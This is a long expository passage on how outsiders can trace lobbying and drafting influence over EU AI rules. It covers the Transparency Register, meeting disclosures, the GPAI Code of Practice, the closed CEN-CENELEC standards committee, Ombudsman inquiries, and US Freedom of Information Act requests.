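Organisations that lobby the EU institutions publish their budgets and interests in a shared database, the Transparency Register, and many officials and politicians have to publish whom they meet. Outsiders can look up both in minutes without filing a request, sometimes while a law is still under negotiation. These records are fairly good evidence of who had access to the people writing AI rules, but poor evidence of what the lobbyists asked for.

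### Who has to register

The Parliament and the Commission set up a joint register in 2011. The Council joined under a new agreement, in force since 1 July 2021, which covers any activity meant to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. The institutions call the register mandatory, but each one requires registration only for certain things that lobbyists want, such as a meeting with a commissioner, so a company that doesn't need these can lobby without registering.

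Three officials who help to run the register, Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), in *Transparency in European Public Affairs*, described the rules as they stood on 19 November 2025, the day the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus:

| Whom the lobbyist wants to meet | Rule |
|---|---|
| Commissioners, their cabinets and all Commission managers | They may meet only registered lobbyists. They must publish the meetings, with minutes within two weeks |
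| Other Commission staff | The Commission strongly recommends that they check the register first |
| Members of the European Parliament | Parliament recommends that they meet only registered lobbyists. They must publish scheduled meetings about parliamentary business |
| Parliament's managers, from heads of unit upwards | They may meet only registered lobbyists |
| The Council's secretary-general and directors-general | They may meet only registered lobbyists |
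| Other Council staff | They should consider whether meeting an unregistered lobbyist is appropriate and consult their manager |
| National ministers, ambassadors and officials | No EU requirement, though a government may adopt one for its office in Brussels |

Lobbyists also need to register to get a Parliament entry badge (Parliament issues 6,000 to 7,000 a year) or to speak at a hearing there.

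The largest gap is in the last row of the table, which covers everyone who negotiated the Omnibus for the Council, from the working party to the Cypriot presidency. None of them had to publish whom they met or turn away unregistered lobbyists, unless their governments had chosen to adopt such rules. The gap in the Commission's rules is smaller but still matters, because the official who drafts an article often has no management role and so isn't covered.

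The agreement also excludes some contacts that most people would call lobbying, such as chance encounters and replies to an official's direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise. The second exclusion matters for a technical subject like AI. If an official asks a company how long it would take to add a detectable marker to AI-generated images, the company's answer is not lobbying under the agreement, even though it could determine the deadline in the law.

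Churches, political parties, international organisations and public authorities don't have to register. The exemption covers foreign governments, unless they act through an intermediary or an office without diplomatic status. A US diplomat can therefore press the Commission to weaken the AI Act without registering.

### What an entry contains and who checks it

An entry gives contact details, the EU policies the organisation tries to influence, the people and money it uses to do so, and any EU funding it receives. The financial information depends on the type of organisation. Companies and trade associations declare what they spend on lobbying, including payments to intermediaries. Consultancies and law firms declare what each client pays them. Think tanks, campaign groups and others without commercial interests declare their whole budget and its sources.

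Adding these figures together would give a misleading total. A campaign group's budget may include rent and school visits, while a company's figure should cover only lobbying. If an AI company hires a consultancy, the same payment appears in both the company's entry and the consultancy's.

The register's Secretariat, staffed by all three institutions, checks the information and asks registrants about anything doubtful. In 2024 it checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing entries. By mid-November 2025 it had made more than 6,000 checks on new applications but just over 1,800 on existing registrants. The growing number of applicants seems to have left less time for checking organisations already on the register. Navarro and colleagues' description does not suggest that the Secretariat audits registrants' accounts.

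Registrants must follow a code of conduct that forbids them to seek information or decisions through improper behaviour. The Secretariat can investigate a breach, after a complaint or on its own initiative, and remove the registrant from the register. The registrant then loses the meetings and badges that depend on registration. It can ask a board of the three institutions' secretaries-general to review the decision, and after that go to the EU courts or the Ombudsman.

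It is doubtful how well this works in practice. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending and management, examined the register in its special report 05/2024. The court's notice *Lobbying lawmakers* (2024) notes that the audit focused on 2019 to 2022, and that the European Ombudsman had recently found maladministration by the Secretariat because it failed to carry out meaningful investigations.

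The auditors found that lobbyists did not have to register to meet staff below the level of director-general, which means most staff, according to Belga's *Court of Auditors warns of inadequate rules for lobbyists at European institutions*. They also found that the institutions had the tools to remove lobbyists only for administrative reasons. They wanted better checks on entries, mainly because campaign groups might not disclose who funds them, and thought the website gave the public too little information on key aspects of lobbying. Noestlinger summed up the report for Reuters in *EU auditors say lobbyists can easily slip under bloc’s radar*, writing that lobbyists can "easily bypass" the rules.

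The institutions have since partly closed the first gap. The Commission extended its rule to all managers in December 2024, and Parliament did the same in May 2025. The Council's rule still covers no one below director-general.

Enforcement has changed less visibly. The Secretariat can remove an organisation for misconduct, but the officials' presentation gives figures only for checks, not for investigations or removals. In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Secretariat says that when it doubts an entry, it engages in "constructive cooperation" with the registrant and gives instructions for correcting it. This is a sensible way to handle honest mistakes, but it does little to deter an organisation from deliberately understating its spending, since the likely result of being caught is a request to correct the figure.

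The auditors had hoped to influence a planned 2025 review of the agreement. A working group of the three institutions discussed a revision, and the Transparency Register published the group's minutes and a list of possible measures in November 2025.

### Looking up one company

Siemens, the German industrial group, is a useful example because it makes factory equipment and trains as well as AI software. Campaigners also blame it for some of the changes in the AI Omnibus. It should be one of the easier cases because it is a large registered company that openly meets the Commission.

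Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels and regularly meets the Commission, according to The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest*. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, has a stake in the matter because it wants the Commission to drop the company's chairman as an adviser, but the amount comes from public declarations. It covers everything Siemens lobbies about, so readers can't tell from it how much went on AI.

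The register also links each organisation to the meetings that commissioners, Commission managers and members of Parliament have declared with it. For the Omnibus, the obvious lists to search are those of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, and of Parliament's two rapporteurs, Kokalari and McNamara. A listed meeting shows that the company had access to that person on that day. If no meeting is listed, the company may still have met an official without management duties, or sent its trade association instead.

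Of these records, the Commission's minutes are the most likely to show what a lobbyist asked for. If Siemens had met a commissioner's cabinet on 27 March 2026, the day after the first trilogue, the minutes should have been online by 10 April, more than two weeks before the second trilogue. No access request on the AI Act or the Omnibus produced a trilogue table that quickly. But a Commission official decides what goes into the minutes, and could write only that both sides "exchanged views on simplification", from which a reader would learn almost nothing. Members of Parliament have to publish only information about the meeting, not minutes.

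A listed meeting can also help with a document request, because the outsider can ask for any paper the company handed over on that date instead of guessing what exists. The reply to a request registered on 10 April would have been due around 4 May, allowing for the public holiday, which was three days before the political deal. With the extension that the Commission often uses, the reply would have come after the deal.

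Even a complete search of the register and meeting lists would not show whether lobbying changed the law. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* says in its headline that Siemens "helped gut the AI Act". Siemens had an obvious commercial interest in how the law treats AI in machinery, and the final text did change the rules for machinery, but a meeting list can't show that one led to the other. To look for a link, an outsider would need to compare the company's written proposals with the law. On the Council's side, the lobbying may have begun with the German government, which the EU rules on meetings do not cover.

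### What the spending totals can bear

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two campaign groups whose staff requested AI Act tables in 2022 and 2023, regularly add up what the digital industry declares in the register. Their total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025). Meta declared €10 million a year, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had recently arrived in Brussels and added to the total.

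Euronews reported that the ten biggest spenders accounted for €49 million in 2025, up from €40 million in 2023. They made up about a third of the 2025 total, but their €9 million increase was less than a quarter of the overall growth since 2023. Most of the growth came from other spenders, which is easy to miss in coverage that focuses on Meta and Amazon.

These figures have several weaknesses. Companies declare their spending in bands rather than exact amounts, and the two groups used a conservative calculation, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a reposted article about the study. Each company also decides which salaries, events and reports count as lobbying. Inflation accounts for some of the growth since 2021, and some may come from organisations that were already lobbying and registered only because the rules became stricter that year.

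The choice of which organisations to count affects the total even more. A 2026 study by the same two groups put the tech sector's spending at only €73 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (2026). The figure is lower because the study covers only the 173 companies and associations, across all industries, that declare at least €1 million a year (LobbyControl, *Lobby League 2026*, 2026), not because tech lobbying fell by half. Together they declared €381.75 million, and tech was still the biggest spender, ahead of finance at €66 million and energy at €52 million.

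The totals are therefore reliable enough to show that tech companies spend more on EU lobbying than other industries and that their spending has grown a lot. The declarations are too imprecise to support a figure as exact as a 33.6% rise in two years. The total also doesn't measure AI lobbying alone, since it includes work on telecoms, consumer law and every other issue the industry lobbies on.

Meeting lists are better for that because they usually name a subject. Tech companies lobbied on AI more than any other topic in the first half of 2025, according to the two groups' analysis in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). In those six months, large tech companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament, or about three per working day in total, according to Marinescu's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*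 (2025). Amazon met the Commission most often, and Meta met members of Parliament most often.

Business gets most of the listed meetings with commissioners' offices on other subjects too. In 2025 individual companies had 40% of them, trade associations 29% and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 16%, according to an analysis by Table.Media cited in The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026). NGOs had 22% during von der Leyen's first term. These counts don't measure influence, but they are probably more reliable than the spending totals because they depend on what officials declare rather than on how a company does its accounts.

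### Routes that the records miss

Some influence appears in the register under another name. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* has the best collection of examples. SOMO is a Dutch research group critical of large companies, and it printed replies from the organisations it accuses. Most of its detailed cases concern the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, so they show methods AI companies could use rather than what happened on the Omnibus.

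Trade associations are the most ordinary route. They register, declare their spending and often name their members. CCIA's members, for example, include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Outsiders can't see which member wanted a particular amendment or whether some members opposed it, which suits a company that doesn't want to ask for weaker safety rules under its own name.

Funded research is harder to classify. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. It belongs to ITIF, a larger think tank whose supporters include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. ITIF told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without their money, and that it has criticised large tech companies too. That may well be true, but the funding can still matter because it pays for more work by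 people who already agree with the companies. A registered think tank's entry lists its funders but doesn't show who paid for a particular study.

Companies also buy studies directly from economic consultancies. Amazon commissioned two reports from Oxera during the debate on the Digital Markets Act, and CCIA commissioned a third. All three warned that the law would harm innovation or growth. Oxera says such work is "evidence-based analysis" and does not qualify as lobbying. If its clients take the same view, they can leave the cost out of their declared lobbying budgets.

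Just before important votes, the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the European Parliament voting recommendations that listed small businesses as signatories. When journalists contacted these businesses, most did not remember signing. A lobbying firm ran the council, and Google paid for the council's EU work. The council answered that its website discloses the partnership with Google. That is a fair point, but a member reading the letter just before a vote was unlikely to check the website.

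Third parties host some meetings. In September 2021 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank that Apple helps to fund, invited the EU justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner with Apple to discuss EU digital rules. No notes exist. The Commission's current rules require minutes of commissioners' meetings with lobbyists, but a host could still argue that a round-table dinner doesn't count as one.

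Lobbying national governments is probably the most important way to influence AI rules, given how much those governments decide. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft travelled to Europe to see senior politicians. France, Germany and Italy later turned against strict binding rules for general-purpose models, the kind those companies sell, and pushed for self-regulation. SOMO concludes that the lobbying worked. The order of events fits that conclusion but is weak evidence by itself, because France and Germany also had their own AI companies to protect. Lists of ministers' meetings could help test the claim, but the EU does not require them. Some countries, including France and Germany, have their own lobbying registers, so a researcher would have to search country by country under different rules.

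### Advisers from industry

A company has less need to request a meeting if someone close to it already works with the institution. The Commission's first major advisory group on AI, set up in 2018, had 56 experts, and SOMO counted 37 of them as representing the tech industry. The Commission now requires organisations, and individuals who represent a shared interest, to register before they join such a group, but it exempts people it appoints in a personal capacity.

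The most prominent recent case is Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of Siemens and a former chief executive of the software company SAP. In 2026 the Commission made him its special envoy for industrial AI, to advise von der Leyen and Virkkunen on speeding up the use of AI in European industry. Euronews revealed the choice at the end of May, about three weeks after the deal on the AI Omnibus. Forty-one centre-left members of Parliament soon raised concerns about a possible conflict of interest (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*).

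The Commission's rules require each commissioner to ensure that an adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the advisory role. In a letter of 10 June, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (The Good Lobby, 2026), campaign groups quoted this rule and argued that no safeguard could resolve Snabe's conflict of interest. In Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said that Snabe owns shares in AI companies worth millions of euros.

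The Commission had already defended the appointment on 4 June. Snabe would suspend his work on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). The Commission also announced safeguards for when he returns to industry. An envoy for industrial AI needs to know the industry, and most people who know it have ties to it. But suspending a board seat does not remove a shareholding, and MLex still described him as chairman of Siemens in September.

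The Commission did not answer the groups' letter, so the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into its silence, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). A wider inquiry followed a complaint by four civil society organisations. It concerns whether the appointment complied with the EU's staff rules and the Commission's rules on special advisers, according to the European Ombudsman's case page of 12 November, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026).

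Snabe's ties to industry are public, unlike many lobbyists' contacts. If he meets von der Leyen as chairman of Siemens, she has to list the meeting and publish minutes, but his conversations with her as her special adviser are presumably internal. Companies' meetings with him may also go unlisted, because the duty to publish meetings does not obviously apply to special advisers.

The Ombudsman can ask for the Commission's internal assessment of the conflict, which an outsider would have to request and perhaps challenge a refusal to get. Her inquiries into document access took about five months on average in 2025. If this inquiry takes as long, it will end in April 2027, a month after Snabe's term ends.

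## Codes of practice and technical standards written outside the legislature

The lobbying rules cover people who meet commissioners, officials and members of Parliament. But much of what the AI Act requires in practice comes from texts that other people write after the law has passed. Outside experts drafted the Code of Practice on general-purpose models for the Commission's AI Office, and two private bodies write the harmonised standards for high-risk systems at the Commission's request. An outsider can request the papers behind the Code because the Commission holds them, but it says it does not hold the equivalent papers for the standards, which are on a private platform.

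### What the law leaves open

The EU has written product safety law in two layers since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements", and standards bodies work out the technical detail, as the European Commission explained to the Ombudsman in February 2026. This spares legislators from voting on test procedures, which few of them could judge and which may change faster than laws.

Companies don't have to follow the standards, but they have a strong reason to. According to the European Commission's revised request for the standards, once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a high-risk system that meets the standard also meets the parts of the AI Act the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove compliance another way.

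The first AI Act standard, on quality management, reached that stage on 14 October 2026, according to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*. A draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment the same month. Napolitano argues that the draft will effectively determine what counts as fair, and cites a 2025 Dutch ruling that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory.

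Suppose an AI system shows an advert for mechanics to 900 men and 100 women because men are more likely to click on it. The system would fail a test that compares how many men and women see the advert, but it might pass one that compares only people who are equally likely to click. Choosing the test is therefore a decision about equality as well as a technical one.

Under Commitment 8 of the EU GPAI Code of Practice, companies are to assign four responsibilities for managing systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The commitment was still unclear enough that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out to interpret it. The report's stated methods cover the wording, context and purpose, but not the drafting history.

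A private committee's slow work on technical standards has helped to delay rules in the EU's AI Act that legislators had already agreed. In its proposal for the AI Omnibus, the European Commission named the lack of harmonised standards among the problems that could jeopardise the Act's application. The EU then postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

Regulation 1049/2001 reaches both processes only as far as an EU institution holds the papers, which makes a large difference:

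| | Code of Practice | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the drafting | The Commission's AI Office | CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies |
| Drafts | Participants commented on three | The public can comment on one, near the end |
| Lists of participants | The Commission holds them | On a private platform, without employers |
| Minutes | The Commission holds those of workshops | On the same platform |
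| Final text | Public | Available on request after citation in the Official Journal |

Neither text goes through the legislative procedure, so the Commission could also argue that the strict standard for legislative documents does not apply.

### Drafting the Code

The Commission opened a consultation on 30 July 2024 and received 427 submissions. In September it appointed thirteen experts to draft the Code and gather feedback through plenary sessions and workshops, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The Commission holds about 354 general feedback forms on the first draft, 229 on the second and 158 on the third. Interest may have faded, but part of the drop is probably because later rounds also had separate forms for individual working groups.

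Participants could watch the text change from draft to draft, which the public cannot do during a trilogue. Before the experts had finished, publishers complained that the drafts conflicted with copyright law, and tech companies found them too restrictive.

Access to the drafters is more disputed. In an April 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed that large tech companies had more access than others and "enjoyed structural advantages". The Commission denied that they had more access. Attendance lists and workshop minutes would help settle this, though they would not cover private conversations. The thirteen experts came from outside the Commission, so its duty to publish meetings with lobbyists does not seem to have covered calls they received from companies.

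### The hired consultancies

The AI Office also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to help with the drafting process. The month after their report, the same two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman about the choice of Wavestone and Intellera, arguing that both had a commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI.

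In 2023, Wavestone said it would work with Microsoft to bring the AI assistant Copilot into French companies. It won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns a lot from selling generative AI services.

The Commission's tender excluded bidders with conflicting interests that "may negatively affect the contract performance". Under that wording, the campaigners only had to show that the consultancies' interests could affect the work, not that the consultancies had changed anything in the Code. The business ties Kroet describes make their complaint reasonable. How serious the conflict was depends on what the consultancies did. Booking rooms for workshops would give them little influence, but summarising hundreds of feedback forms for thirteen busy experts could give them a lot.

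### A request for the contributors' names

In December 2025, some months after the Code was published, a researcher asked the Commission who had contributed to it. The request covered individual experts other than the chairs and vice-chairs, the organisations in each drafting round, the tasks of the two consultancies, and submissions on systemic risk. The Commission registered the request on 8 December, extended the deadline to 29 January 2026 and then missed the new deadline by eight working days.

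The Commission replied on 10 February and proposed a "fair solution", in which the requester agrees to narrow a large request. It listed the kinds of documents it held and asked the researcher to choose 15. It also asked for the purpose of the request, although applicants do not have to give a reason.

The researcher answered that no law sets a limit of 15 and sent a list of about 1,440 documents, nearly all of them feedback forms and consultation submissions. The list also included the names of all participants, the names of participating organisations, and five sets of workshop minutes. The researcher offered to accept the minutes instead of the two lists of names, to limit the general forms to those about safety and security, and to wait longer than the legal deadline.

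The Commission later sent 17 attachments in three messages. The covering messages do not describe the contents, and one attachment can contain many forms, so the number is a poor guide to how much the researcher received. The Commission could most easily withhold individuals' names, as personal data. Organisations' names lack that protection and are more useful for finding out which interests were represented.

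Checking 1,440 documents for personal data and business secrets is a lot of work, so the Commission had a fair reason to ask for a smaller request. But 15 documents would have been about 1% of the list, far too few to compare what companies and campaign groups had said. O'Reilly had earlier suggested telling lobbyists in advance that their submissions are in principle public. This would have suited the Code well, and the AI Office could then have published the forms after each round.

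### The Code's energy provisions

A dispute about energy use raised the question of who is responsible for the Code's wording. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date information on the energy the models use, including during development. A member of the European Parliament noticed that the Code seems to exempt providers from this requirement in some circumstances, and asked the Commission to make the Code consistent with the Act.

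The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The member complained, and Anjinho opened inquiry 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, a date recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to justify this view of its powers and to explain how it would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give the Code "general validity" across the EU.

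Anjinho closed the inquiry in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Her decision does not change the Code. If the Commission is right about its powers, no public body has to defend any individual sentence in the Code, because the outside experts wrote it and the Commission assessed it only as a whole.

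The member could find the discrepancy by comparing two published texts. An outsider would need the feedback forms and workshop minutes to learn who, if anyone, had asked for the exemption.

### How the standards committee works

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission formally asked them for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and revised the request in 2025.

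National bodies appoint the experts who write the drafts. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers without a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission had also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a substitute. According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that standard deals with risks to the organisation, not to people's health, safety and rights.

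A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national standards body. The members then vote, and the Commission checks the result before citing it in the Official Journal. After that, Parliament or a national government can still object formally. In one respect this process is more open than a trilogue, because outsiders can read and comment on a nearly final text before the vote.

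Outsiders cannot follow the negotiations that produce a CEN or CENELEC standard. The two bodies' rules state that working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. Minutes and a list of experts are available only on a platform that requires a login. The list shows which national body appointed each expert but not their employer, so an engineer from an American company could appear only as an appointee of the Irish standards body. A code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who said something outside the official minutes, or that person's affiliation, without consent.

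The Commission points out that anyone interested can ask their national body to let them take part, which would give them access to the minutes. But they would then have to follow the same rules, so they could read the minutes and not be free to publish them.

CEN and CENELEC say they have done more to inform the public about AI standards than is customary for other standards, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, publishes the newsletter, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). It carries news such as a Commission consultation on reporting serious AI incidents. This helps readers keep up with the subject, but it does not replace minutes of meetings.

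### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that it had identified 143 members of JTC 21. According to Euronews, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55%, while 9% came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

The Commission said at the time that the full list had more than 200 experts, and acknowledged that industry was still the majority. In February 2026, however, it told the Ombudsman that, according to a questionnaire launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half.

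Both counts could be roughly right, because Corporate Europe Observatory had missed at least 57 people and membership may have changed. The questionnaire's category of independents might also include self-employed consultants who work for AI companies. Outsiders can't check this, since the questionnaire's results are on the private platform too.

Judging by the numbers alone also somewhat overstates industry's control. The EU funds four organisations, which represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers, to take part in standards work of all kinds. Their grants average between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year each. The small-business organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. However, the committee held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office. The Commission replied that the national body chooses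 the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary.

### The refused request

On 12 May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of that working group. The request was well timed because the group was drafting the quality management standard, which the Commission did not cite until 17 months later.

The Commission's department for digital policy answered on 28 August, long after the legal deadline. It wrote that it "does not receive agendas and minutes directly" and did not hold documents that showed the affiliations. The claim about affiliations is plausible, since the platform does not list employers. The claim about agendas and minutes is harder to accept, because Commission officials attend the meetings and five from the AI Office's regulation unit can log in to the committee's folders, where the minutes are.

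The Commission can read the minutes without "holding" them under the narrow definition in its December 2024 rules, because the platform that hosts them belongs to CEN and the international standards body ISO. It is unknown whether a court would accept this, because Corporate Europe Observatory did not file the confirmatory application it needed before it could sue.

A narrower request, for the standards bodies' progress reports and the Commission's comments on the drafts, might do better. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have ensured that different interests can take part, and Commission officials wrote comments on the drafts in February 2025. The Commission ought to hold both sets of documents, and it would struggle to argue that a report on participation is a trade secret.

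### The Ombudsman's decision on the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, with public affiliations and minutes, and a requirement that consultants name their clients. Ombudsman Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. She wrote in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the standards involve "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights, and that following them can in practice be the only way to show compliance.

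She also questioned the Commission's statement that January that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". The Court of Justice's 2016 ruling in *James Elliott Construction* had required the Commission to subject standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that CEN and CENELEC decide the technical content.

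The Commission rejected using the expert-group rules for standards committees because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems and understand them best. That is a good argument against copying the conflict rule, but not against publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

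Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve more of civil society. She encouraged the Commission to use its available means to make the bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

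The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), has a headline that sounds more critical than the decision. The decision cleared the Commission but did not establish that the drafting was transparent. The Ombudsman can investigate only EU bodies, so she assessed how the Commission supervises CEN and CENELEC, not their secrecy rules. The inquiry took 14 months and ended six weeks after the first standard took effect.

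### What the Public.Resource.Org judgment opened

The best-known court victory on access to standards is *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P), which the Court of Justice decided on 5 March 2024. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for harmonised standards, and it refused to release them. Because standards bodies sell such texts and claim copyright in them, the exception for commercial interests can protect them from disclosure.

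The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they have legal effects and so form part of EU law, which people must be able to access freely. The Commission accepts that it must now release such standards. For the AI Act, this has covered the quality management standard since October 2026.

The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It does not regard a draft standard as part of EU law, because following a standard creates no presumption of compliance until the Official Journal cites it. This is sensible for drafts. The Commission goes further and concludes that it must refuse access to all preparatory content because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

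The judgment may not require the release of minutes, but it doesn't make their release unlawful. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote to the Commission on 30 April 2026 that the Court "did not take a position" on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission would still have to apply the usual test of harm and public interest to each document. A list of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales of a standard.

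The judgment therefore only indirectly helps someone who wants to know how a standard came about. If they have a copy of the public enquiry draft, they can compare it with the final text and see what changed late in the process, but not who asked for the changes or what happened before the enquiry. A future court could extend the reasoning to minutes, on the ground that people need to know how the law was made as well as what it requires. Even then, the right of access would cover only papers that the Commission holds.

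### Whether the drafting should be confidential

The Commission gives personal data and copyright as its two main reasons for keeping the committee's records private. The experts are mostly private individuals, not elected politicians, and some might not want their names attached to a controversial rule on bias. CEN and CENELEC earn part of their income from selling standards, and free drafts could reduce those sales.

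A third reason seems stronger, though the Commission does not spell it out. The ban on revealing who said what lets an engineer admit that a test favoured by their employer doesn't work. With full public minutes, companies might send lobbyists to read out approved positions, and the standards could get worse. Companies may also hesitate to explain how their systems fail if competitors and journalists can read the explanation.

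These reasons justify less secrecy than the committee practises. Copyright protects the text of a draft, but not information about how many people a company sends. CEN and CENELEC could protect personal data by naming the organisations but not the individuals, and protect frank discussion by publishing minutes that record proposals and decisions but not individual remarks. The case for disclosure is clearest for consultants, because even the other experts may not know whose interests they represent unless their clients are named.

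Standards bodies also have to interpret fundamental rights, which weakens the case for treating this as ordinary technical work. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, had already raised the concern that they seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to do so. The Commission has since brought in more experts on rights, which helps with expertise, but legitimacy is harder to provide when the public can't identify a committee's members.

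The delay to the high-risk rules is another reason for openness. Some companies benefited from it, though nothing public suggests that they slowed the work down on purpose, and it may have been late simply because it was difficult. The minutes are the most obvious place to look for the cause.

The best opportunity to change this is a new law on standardisation. The Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). Parliament and the Council could use the new regulation to require standards bodies to publish affiliations and summary minutes for any standard that supports an EU law. This requirement would probably come too late for the AI standards now being finished.

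## Records requests and lobbying reports in the United States

The EU's access law covers the drafting of AI standards only where the Commission holds the documents. The American equivalent, the Freedom of Information Act, has a larger gap because it does not apply to Congress, which writes federal laws, or to the President and his closest staff, who announced the main federal agreement on AI safety in 2026. Lobbying reports partly make up for this. Companies that lobby the federal government have to file them every quarter, listing the bills they lobbied on and their total spending, but not what they asked for.

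### How a Freedom of Information Act request works

Anyone can use the Act, including a foreigner living abroad. It covers federal agencies such as the Department of Commerce, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models for the government. A request goes through up to four steps:

1. The requester describes the records and writes to the agency that is likely to hold them.
2. The agency has 20 working days to say what it will release and what it will withhold. It can take 10 more in "unusual circumstances". The records themselves may come later.
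3. After a refusal, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who has another 20 working days to decide.
4. The requester can then sue in a federal district court. If the agency misses a deadline, they can sue without waiting for its answer.

The Act is clearly stronger than the EU's law at the last step, court review. The judge considers the refusal afresh, and the agency has to justify it. The judge can also order the agency to hand over the records, which the EU's General Court cannot do.

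Agencies often miss the deadlines for answering records requests. They received about 1.5 million requests in the 2024 fiscal year and ended it with more than 260,000 overdue, according to the Justice Department's annual summary.

Two of the Act's nine exemptions matter most for AI rules. Exemption 5 protects the government's internal deliberations, and Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Suppose an AI company emails Commerce a suggested definition of "frontier model" and attaches a spreadsheet of its computing costs. An official forwards the email to a colleague with comments. The agency could probably withhold the comments under Exemption 5 and the spreadsheet under Exemption 4. But Exemption 5 covers only memos and letters within or between agencies, and the courts do not normally extend it to messages from outsiders pursuing their own interests. The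 requester would therefore have a good chance of getting the company's suggested definition.

Since 2016 an agency has also had to show, for most of the exemptions, that it reasonably foresees harm from releasing the record. There is no general public-interest override like the one in the EU regulation. Companies usually get notice before an agency releases their business information, and they can sue to stop the release.

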